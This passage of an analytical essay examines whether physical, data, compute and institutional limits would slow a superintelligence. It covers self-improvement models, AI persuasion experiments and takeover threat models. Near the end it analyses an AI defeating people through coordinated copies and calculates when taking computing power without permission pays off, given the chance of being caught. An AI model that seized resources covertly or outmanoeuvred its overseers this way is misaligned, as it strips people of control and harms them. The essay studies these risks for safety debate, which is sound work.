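This matters a great deal when a task takes many attempts. Suppose an AI has to try 1,000 versions one after another, learning from each. It would finish in ten seconds if each attempt took ten milliseconds, but it would need 19 years if each took a week. A thousand extra laboratories would let it test more proteins at the same time, but the first result would still take a week.

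A blog post by billjackson7, *Interface bound agents #3*, puts the same idea in terms of information. A microphone that takes f measurements a second can capture only vibrations slower than f/2 a second. Speech uses vibrations of roughly 300 to 3,400 a second. An AI that receives 100 measurements a second therefore can't make out what people are saying, however intelligent it is, but with 8,000 a second it can understand them about as well as over a telephone. Similarly, an AI that can send a machine only a certain number of bits a second can't control the machine in more detail than those bits can describe.

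A narrow channel can still have large effects. An order to evacuate a city fits in a text message. Speech is also slow, yet people have used it to build cities and run armies. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that the slowness of speech forces people to form deep mental models of the world and of one another, so that they can communicate a lot in a few words. A superintelligence might make up for slow channels in the same way, by working out in advance which few measurements or instructions matter most.

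Biology shows how limiting sensors can be. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) describes a white blood cell chasing bacteria across a dish, constantly sensing where they are and correcting its course. Researchers' best method for studying the cell measures 20,000 variables, but only once, because it kills the cell. Plesa argues that existing instruments can be fast, harmless to the cell or able to measure many things, but not all three at once. An AI would need all three to steer a living cell by feedback.

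Better instruments would partly remove this limit, and intelligence helps in designing them. Plesa's argument therefore fits well with that of Amodei, who expects new instruments to bring much of the progress in biology. But somebody still has to build and calibrate each instrument before it yields data.

### Whether new technology could work at the first attempt

In the early debates about superintelligence, some people warned that an AI might go from roughly human intelligence to nanotechnology in seconds. Quinn points out that the AI would have to improve itself extremely fast and then be clever enough to design the technology correctly at the first attempt.

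Disagreement about this remains wide. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks what would happen if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes three answers:

- On the "fast takeoff" view, AI first becomes vastly superhuman through software alone. It then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technology that people would have taken centuries to develop.
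- On the "slow takeoff" view, AI also has to automate the physical work behind its own hardware, such as making chips. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- Many sceptics think research would become modestly faster, or that AI would merely prevent it from slowing down.

Yudkowsky has long taken fast development seriously. In his story "That Alien Message", people design molecular machines for another universe by simulating its physics, then get its inhabitants to make the parts, and the machines work. The underlying argument doesn't depend on the story. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. In 1929, Paul Dirac wrote that they had found the laws behind the whole of chemistry, and that the difficulty was solving the equations. If people run many experiments only because they can't work out the answer, a mind better at working things out would need fewer.

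A designer also doesn't have to predict everything. Engineers make a bridge several times stronger than necessary so they don't need to know its exact load. Similarly, an AI could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to calculate and avoid those that depend on fine details.

The James Webb Space Telescope is a complicated machine that worked at the first attempt. After its launch in 2021 it had to unfold itself far from Earth, where nobody could repair it, and any of more than 300 faults could have ruined the mission. But its engineers had spent many years and about $10 billion on preparations, including a lot of physical testing, and in one ground test they found tears in its sunshield. SpaceX developed its first rocket much more cheaply, and three launches failed before one reached orbit in 2008, although rocket science was by then decades old.

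Critics of Yudkowsky's view think that calculation can't replace enough of this testing. On an ordinary computer, the computation needed to solve the equations of chemistry exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations, which introduce errors. An error of 6 kilojoules per mole is less than 2% of the energy of a typical bond between two carbon atoms, but at room temperature, an error of that size in the energy needed to start a reaction changes its predicted speed about tenfold. Quantum computers may eventually make such calculations much more accurate, but the calculations wouldn't reveal an impurity in a chemical or a fault in a machine that nobody has inspected.

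AlphaFold partly supports both sides. It avoided a calculation that had looked necessary, but only because biologists had already measured so many protein shapes. No such collection exists for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

The disagreement is easier to judge as a question about numbers. If each experiment has to wait for the one before, a project takes at least

number of rounds × time per round

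If each round took two weeks, an AI would need two weeks to develop its technology in one round, about nine months in 20 rounds, and 19 years in 500. Nobody knows which of these is realistic for advanced molecular machines. Success within seconds would require almost no physical steps, which is very hard to believe, since even making the first parts takes longer than that. But nine months would still be extremely fast for a technology that people might take a century to develop.

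### People and institutions as means of action

An AI without a body can act through people. Amodei assumes that his imagined AI could order materials, hire people and direct experiments, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. It could direct a very large number of people this way, but they would work at human speed and may refuse or make mistakes. Institutions add further delays, since a new law or building usually needs approval from several authorities, each with its own timetable.

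Teslo argues that these delays hold back medicine more than any shortage of intelligence does. She compares medicine with housing. People have known how to build better homes for decades, but homes have become more expensive because governments lack the political will to allow enough building. She also describes the scientists who used a custom-made gene-editing therapy to save an infant known as "baby KJ". They have all the science they need to treat the next child, but manufacturing costs, which are partly due to regulation, make doing so difficult.

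Her most general evidence is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). For decades, the number of new drugs that regulators approved per dollar of research fell, even though scientists' tools improved enormously. If better science hasn't made drugs cheaper to develop, she argues, more intelligence may not do so either.

The comparison is imperfect because each new drug has to improve on the ones that already exist, which makes the task harder over time. Productivity might have fallen even faster without the better tools. Teslo also notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade. One reason is that genetics now helps companies predict which drugs will work, which is the kind of improvement Amodei expects from AI. Another reason, which supports Teslo's argument, is that companies have turned to cancers and rare diseases, for which regulators often demand less evidence.

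She also points to China, where she thinks faster trials have helped. Chinese companies now account for more than half of the deals in which large Western drug firms buy the rights to new drugs, up from none ten years ago. China also invested heavily in science over that period, so it's unclear how much of this success came from faster trials. Still, China's example suggests that governments can loosen some of the human constraints without waiting for a superintelligence.

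An employee of an AI company gave Teslo a different reply at a dinner, saying that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and already did better than professional debaters. If so, it could talk voters and officials into changing the rules.

### How persuasive AI is

His claim about debaters is correct for written conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

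| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

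The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from its speed. It answered within a second and wrote about 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Writing to someone is therefore an action in which faster output gives AI a real advantage, at least while they keep reading.

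Another experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give money to charity. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

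Participants had also agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 US registered voters who had already used it for four weeks continued using it for another eight. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

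Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure based on three questions, the hidden persuasion did have a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to make it come up more often. The hidden messages were also weaker than the open conversation, with an estimated effect about a fifth as large among people who received at least one because of the experiment. They were short and appeared in the middle of discussions about something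 else. People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained the chatbot and didn't train it specially to persuade. A determined company could probably achieve more, though it would be easier to catch. A superintelligence might find much better arguments than the models of 2026, or persuade people openly over many conversations, which neither study tested.

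Neither study involved ministers, regulators or judges either. These people hear from opponents, who can use AI to prepare their own arguments, and they often can't act alone even when they are persuaded. Teslo's dinner companion therefore had good evidence that AI can change a willing listener's mind, but much less evidence that it can quickly change a law. If an AI did convince a government to reform clinical trials, the reform could remove delays caused by rules and paperwork, but patients would still have to take each drug long enough to show whether it works.

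## Whether self-improvement removes the limits

Someone who believes the strong claim can accept that an AI would start with limits but argue that it would redesign itself to get past them. It would design faster chips if its own were too slow, and find a better way to learn if it needed too much data. This fifth premise rests on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

Self-improvement cannot remove every limit, because no redesign can change the speed of light or solve the halting problem. But most of the limits on today's AI are far below the ones that physics and logic impose, and self-improvement could raise them a long way. How far and how fast depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and on what they need besides thought.

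### Growth on paper

Many models of self-improvement are versions of one equation:

dA/dt = c × A^φ

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress. If φ is 0, extra capability doesn't speed up progress. If φ is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if φ is 2, it improves four times as fast. In the table, A starts at 1 and c is 0.25 a year.

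| φ | A after 3 years | A after 3.9 years | A after 10 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Steady |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.1 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 12 | Exponential |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | No value | Infinite after 4 years |

With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1985 version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Any φ above 1 eventually leads to infinity, but with φ = 1.01 it would take 400 years.

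An equation for self-improvement stops describing the world at the point where it reaches infinity. Similarly, an equation for bacteria that double every 20 minutes predicts that one bacterium's descendants will outweigh the Earth within two days. They run out of food long before that, but the equation can be accurate for the first few hours. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, isn't sure that anyone who works on these self-improvement models expects a real AI to reach infinity. The models are useful if they describe part of an AI's improvement.

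Nobody knows the value of φ. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of rapid self-improvement have given too little support for their assumptions about growth. φ is hard to determine partly because it depends on the scale used to measure A. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen by roughly the same number of points each year. Ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

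An infinite value would be unremarkable on some measures of performance. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between mistakes on those tasks would become infinite, but it might be no better than before at anything else.

### The time each round takes

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real AI has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. Ord calls the time needed for each round the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold:

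1. The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Whether a self-improving AI could reach infinite capability depends less on the size of each gain than on how long each round of improvement takes. If each round took half as long as the one before, an AI that gained only one unit per round would complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, and its capability would become infinite. An AI that squared its capability every hour would complete only 24 rounds a day, so its capability would still be finite however long it ran.

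Generation times vary with the kind of improvement. An AI can rewrite the instructions and software tools around a model in seconds, but a better way to train models takes months to develop, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord thinks the quickest kinds of improvement would soon run out without progress in the others, and that the time for the whole process is very unlikely to shrink towards zero.

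He therefore finds it plausible that growth would instead speed up while AI took over more of the research and shortened each round, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off.

This weakens the strong claim but doesn't rule out a sudden change. If the shortest possible round took a month and each round doubled the AI's capability, the AI would be 4,096 times as capable after a year. Ord also points out that self-improvement could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

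### Where improvement might stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The table's last column, which isn't his, suggests what an AI would need to get past each one.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict everything | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has only one star to supply energy | Expansion to other stars, which would take a very long time |
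| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A new kind of computer, and factories to make it |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design | A new kind of algorithm |
| Training data | People have never written down much of what some skills require | New data, collected at the speed of the outside world |
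| The starting AI | The first self-improving AI may be unable to find the next step | Help from people, or a different starting point |

Only the limit on algorithms seems like one an AI could overcome by thought and computation alone. Raising the limits on hardware and data requires factories and measurements, which take time and materials. An AI may therefore have to use more of a scarce resource before it can improve itself enough to end the shortage.

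The lower ceilings could also leave two AIs at different levels. Ord notes that self-improvement might stall at a point that depends on where it began, much earlier than discussions of it sometimes assume, which is when it has produced a perfect reasoner.

### Naam's calculation

Naam uses a calculation to support his view that self-improvement would gradually stop. In the original version, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

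The figure seems to come from the square root of 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, a designer with twice the ability can build something √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent. Naam appears to have divided 1.41 by the AI's own intelligence of 2, which gives about 70%. But the team, with an intelligence of 1, had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2, so an AI with twice the team's ability should reach 1.41 times 2, or about 2.83. Gwern pointed out a simpler problem, which is that an AI can always copy itself, so its successor need never be worse than it is.

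The 70% figure is gone from Naam's updated text. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, now has the AI build a successor that is 40% more intelligent than itself. These numbers follow from the rule

next intelligence = 2 × √(current intelligence)

| Designer | Its intelligence | Intelligence of what it builds | Gain over the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 2 | 100% |
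| First AI | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.36 | 19% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 3.67 | 9% |

The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never gets beyond 4, twice the level of the first AI.

That ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were 1.5 instead of 2, the ceiling would be 8 times the team's intelligence, and if it were 1.1, the ceiling would be 2,048 times. Naam chose 2 by analogy with the fastest approximate methods in chemistry, and that analogy is weak evidence about how hard it is to design a mind.

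The calculation also assumes that every designer has the same resources. Under the same square law, intelligence would keep doubling if the first AI had twice the team's computing power, its successor four times as much, and so on. Gwern similarly argues that each doubling needs more computation than the last, but that an AI that can get more computers can keep improving.

Finally, each designer makes one attempt and then hands over to its successor. Suppose the AI instead kept working on the same hardware and built on all its earlier findings. Doubling its intelligence would take four times as much total work, but it would work faster as it improved. Its intelligence would then grow steadily with no ceiling, as in the φ = 0 row of the growth table, so Naam would still be right that there is no explosion, but for a different reason.

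He also compares AI to Intel, which employs tens of thousands of people and uses a vast number of processors to design better processors. The new processors help with the next design, yet this loop has produced steady doublings, so a feedback loop does not have to cause an explosion. The comparison is less useful as a forecast, because better processors gave Intel's engineers better tools but did not make them cleverer or more numerous, whereas AI could also replace the engineers.

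### How strong the loop is

Naam's more recent argument, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), relies on measurements of AI progress. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His estimate describes the loop's current strength, so a better method of research could overturn it.

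Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers an exact condition for a loop that sustains itself. It works like the reproduction number of a disease, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case:

reproduction number = (boost to research × share that survives) ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 30% more productive, but half of that gain is lost in testing, training and release, leaving 15%. If the next improvement is 20% harder to find, the ratio of gain to added difficulty is 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75, and the effect fades over successive rounds. If three-quarters of the gain survived, the ratio would be 1.125, and each improvement would lead to a slightly larger one. Naam's estimate corresponds to a ratio of about 0.1 to 0.2, if it measures the same thing.

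Growth can still end when the number is above 1, because research gets harder as an AI approaches a ceiling. Growth also takes time. If the number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, a small lead can double at most every six months, however much research the company does.

Mikhail Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, modeled scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback. With no feedback, progress from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years in his model. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that stays below 1, is not enough to cause an explosion but still shortens this to 53 years. The strongest feedback he tried shortens it to less than six months. He chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured the quantities behind them.

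### Whether a shortage of chips would slow research

Testing a new idea for improving AI may mean training a model for weeks on thousands of chips. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, argues that companies already have more good ideas than chips to test them on. If so, automating the researchers would bring one large jump in progress, after which the pace would again depend on the supply of chips. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

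Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, still takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops: AI could write better software for AI, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this loop could take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years, though in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* he calls a shortage of compute the best objection.

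Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that interview-based research puts it at 2 to 20 times the usual pace, while Davidson has suggested that AI's capabilities could increase a thousandfold in one year.

Much of the disagreement is about how well extra thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research labour and computing power as the two ingredients of AI research. Economists often combine two such ingredients with the formula

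progress = (½ × labour^r + ½ × experiments^r)^(1/r)

where a number called the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), describes how easily one ingredient replaces the other. The table uses this formula to show what would happen if AI supplied a million times as much research labour while the computing power for experiments stayed the same.

| Elasticity | How well thinking replaces experiments | Increase in the pace of research |
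|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Badly | 2 times |
| 0.83 | Fairly badly | 24 times |
| 1 | Moderately | 1,000 times |
| 2 | Well | 250,000 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, research speeds up once and then its pace levels off, as McGrew expects, but if it is 1 or more, extra labour always keeps helping. Amdahl's law describes the extreme case in which thinking can't replace any experiments.

Better algorithms can also relieve the shortage, because they let the same chips run more experiments. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run three times as many of these experiments after one year and nine times as many after two.

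This reply works only if researchers can keep learning from models of that size. If they need to test each idea on a model as large as the best one they can build, every test uses all the chips, however efficient the algorithms become. Some important ideas seem to need large tests. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses two: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each token. Both help only at large scale, so an automated researcher with little compute for experiments might try such an idea, see no benefit and discard it.

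An AI might avoid this mistake by testing an idea at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. That would work if the trend were smooth, but not if the benefit appeared suddenly. The companies have records that could show how often each happens, but keep them private. Forethought argues for publishing them.

It is also unclear how much software could improve if the hardware stayed the same. One estimate, based on measurements of how language models improve with size and data, implies that an ideal brain could be the size of a honeybee's if it had a million years to learn. Tillman doubts this. Even if the estimate is right, such a brain would be limited by the time it needs to learn instead of by its size.

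### When hardware lags behind software

Even if the software loop does run away, the resulting AI design may need more hardware than anyone has. Burtsev points out that data centres need power, cooling and networks, which take time to build, and that an AI design is useful only once there are enough computers to run it.

He illustrates this with a future in which the software for superintelligence is ready 11.8 years after the software for AGI. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 25% a year. The last column of the table follows from those assumptions.

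| Computing power available when AGI software is ready | Wait for superintelligence software | Wait for enough hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times what AGI needs | 11.8 years | 10.1 years |
| 2 times what AGI needs | 11.8 years | 15.6 years |
| 0.75 times what AGI needs | 11.8 years | 19.6 years |

In the first case the hardware is ready in time. In the second, hardware delays superintelligence by almost four years, and in the third it also delays AGI.

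A growth rate of 25% looks low, because compute per dollar alone has grown about 50% a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, the hardware would be ready before the software in the second case and only a few months after it in the third.

If software went from AGI to superintelligence in six months, hardware would cause a long delay in all three cases, even with 50% growth. The most sudden intelligence explosions are therefore the most likely to run short of hardware, unless better algorithms let a superintelligence run on about as many chips as the AI that designed it. Davidson's scenario depends on something like this.

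The supply of electricity could limit self-improvement. If the first AGI needed a one-gigawatt data centre, and its successor needed 100 times as many chips of the same efficiency, the successor would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the average electricity consumption of the United States. A superintelligence might design better power stations, but somebody would still have to build them, and until then it would have to run on the power already available.

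### Evidence from 2026

AI is doing a growing share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

In the chart Anthropic published, the highest level of automation was still at zero. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against taking the rest of the chart as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies release software moderately faster than before, but they still need engineers, and it's unclear how much their customers have gained. He expects people to remain responsible for the parts of research that are hard to write down as a task. He also worries that researchers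 who use similar AI models will end up with similar ideas.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a related prediction that companies will lose more effort to friction and repetition as they add more agents and compute. In a company with a thousand AI researchers, many may run nearly the same experiment.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

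These numbers are uncertain. The pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, which real research often lacks. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

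METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that fully automated self-improvement could be close, and says a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration.

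The two findings are compatible, because the pace of progress can double without continuing to accelerate. If AI assistance has brought a single jump, progress will continue at the new speed, but if the loop sustains itself, the speed will keep rising. Ord shows that we can't tell which will happen from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Measuring generation times would help, and he suggests that governments could require AI companies to report them.

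METR's estimate is evidence against the view that self-improvement would achieve almost nothing, but it doesn't support the idea that AI will soon stop needing hardware. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of that hardware will presumably serve customers, so the figure doesn't show how fast Anthropic's research could go on a fixed number of chips. It does suggest that Anthropic, whose AI already leads a quarter of its research, expects to need far more chips and electricity.

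## What limited resources mean for the danger

Something doesn't have to be all-powerful to do catastrophic harm. The smallpox virus can't think at all, yet it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. So some people are wrong to conclude that an AI can't be a threat because it still needs chips, electricity and factories.

### Power over an opponent

To win a conflict, an agent needs an advantage over its opponents when and where it matters. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the next year the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He still won in 1521, because tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies had joined him and smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

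Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. They compare it to the best chess program, which you can be sure will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. The AI in their main scenario is still limited, and has to hide, find computers to run on, earn money and get people to do physical work for it.

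One advantage AI could have is the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which accounts for both hardware growth and more efficient algorithms, rises about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, companies could run ten billion AIs for each one they can run today, more than the number of people alive. The number would be lower if more advanced AIs each needed much more computing power.

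Copies can also coordinate closely. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that the strength of an army with modern weapons is proportional to

quality of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²

Suppose 600 attackers face 1,000 equally good defenders. If everyone fights at once, the attackers lose. But if the defenders are in ten separate bases of 100 and can't help one another, the attackers can defeat each base in turn. By Lanchester's rule, they finish with √(600² − 10 × 100²), or about 510 soldiers. The rule simplifies real battles and doesn't describe attacks on computers, but it shows how a well-coordinated group can beat a larger one without having better members.

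An AI would also benefit from speed and from small advantages that add up over many steps. Together these points make a strong case that an AI with real limits could defeat people, but they don't show that it would want to.

### Limits that protect people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under human control. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

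Narayanan and Kapoor care more about power, the ability to change the world, than about intelligence. People get most of their power from technology, so a hostile AI would face people who also have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held up so far, but the persuasion prediction looks weaker because AI has already raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, though the sums were only pence.

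Delays give people time to notice an attack. An AI that has to buy equipment, hire workers or build a factory leaves evidence, such as invoices and electricity bills.

An AI would also depend on people to keep its computers working. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software could restart the training, but people had to replace broken parts. Until robots can do such repairs and run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would eventually stop working.

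This is a good reason to doubt that a sensible AI would try to exterminate people soon, but a weaker reason to expect safety in general. An AI might not care about its own survival, or it might wait for companies to build the robots it needs. It could also try to control people without killing them. Dependence is also mutual, since a country whose banks and hospitals rely on AI can't easily switch it off.

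A limit protects people only if it holds back attackers more than defenders. Most limits affect both sides. Scott Aaronson points out, for example, that hard problems limit brains as well as machines.

| Limit | Effect on an attacking AI | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | It can run fewer copies | They can run fewer monitoring systems, though they start with more hardware |
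| Slow physical work | It has to wait for equipment | They have to wait for vaccines and repairs |
| Unpredictable events | Long, complicated plans tend to fail | They can't tell which attack to prepare for |
| Laws and institutions | It can ignore them until someone enforces them | They need budgets, permission and agreement |
| Strong encryption | It can't read protected messages | They can't read its messages either |

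Defenders own nearly all the hardware at first, which is a large advantage. But they have to protect everything, and an attacker may need to find only one weakness.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will begin to improve itself recursively within two to ten years, producing models so capable that any list of things AI can't do would be out of date. This reply depends on the case for rapid self-improvement, which remains unsettled. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.

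Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be powerful but not to destroy humanity. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but objects that nobody can test its stories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people may get no chance to learn from a failed test, because the first AI able to kill everyone might do so. If they are right, waiting for decisive evidence would be dangerous, but that doesn't make their prediction more likely to be true.

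### Why scarcity can make an AI more dangerous

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would tend to acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom developed a broader version of the argument, known as instrumental convergence. Money, energy and computing power are useful for both curing diseases and making paperclips, so AIs with very different final goals could all try to get more of them. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

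This argument depends on scarcity. An AI that already had unlimited time, energy and materials would gain nothing by taking ours. It might harm people for other reasons, but the strong claim removes one of the main reasons to expect conflict.

Tighter limits can also make an AI more willing to take risks. Suppose an AI cares only about completing one task. Its chance of success is p, and taking extra computing power without permission would raise that chance to p′. If someone catches it, which happens with probability q, it fails. Taking the computing power improves its overall chance if

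q < 1 − p/p′

| Chance of success without the extra power | Chance with it | The risk pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |

An AI that will probably fail anyway has little to lose. Designers could reduce the danger by training it to value permission as well as success, or by letting it report without penalty that a task is too hard.

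The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks limits on computation instead undermine the idea of instrumental convergence. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that an intelligence without built-in values would have to consider far too many possibilities to decide what matters, so no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function, which gives every outcome a score. He also argues that language models get their goals from users' requests and have no drive of their own to survive or compete.

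His argument works against an AI that calculates the best possible action. A limited AI could follow the rule that more money and computing power usually help, as many companies do. Having too little time to consider every possibility makes such simple rules more attractive.

People can't count on an AI to leave the Earth alone just because it could find plenty of resources elsewhere. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI would lose little by sparing it. But Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that having little to lose is not enough to make someone generous. A man with $170 billion could give a stranger $77, about the same share of his wealth, but he usually doesn't. If the AI cared about people even slightly, though, it might be willing to give up that sunlight.

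### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

People might also be safe if an AI gained more from trading with them than from getting rid of them. This hope relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, an AI and a person who can each write reports or inspect machines could both gain from trade, even if the AI is better at both tasks.

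| Worker | Reports per hour | Inspections per hour | Reports given up for each inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

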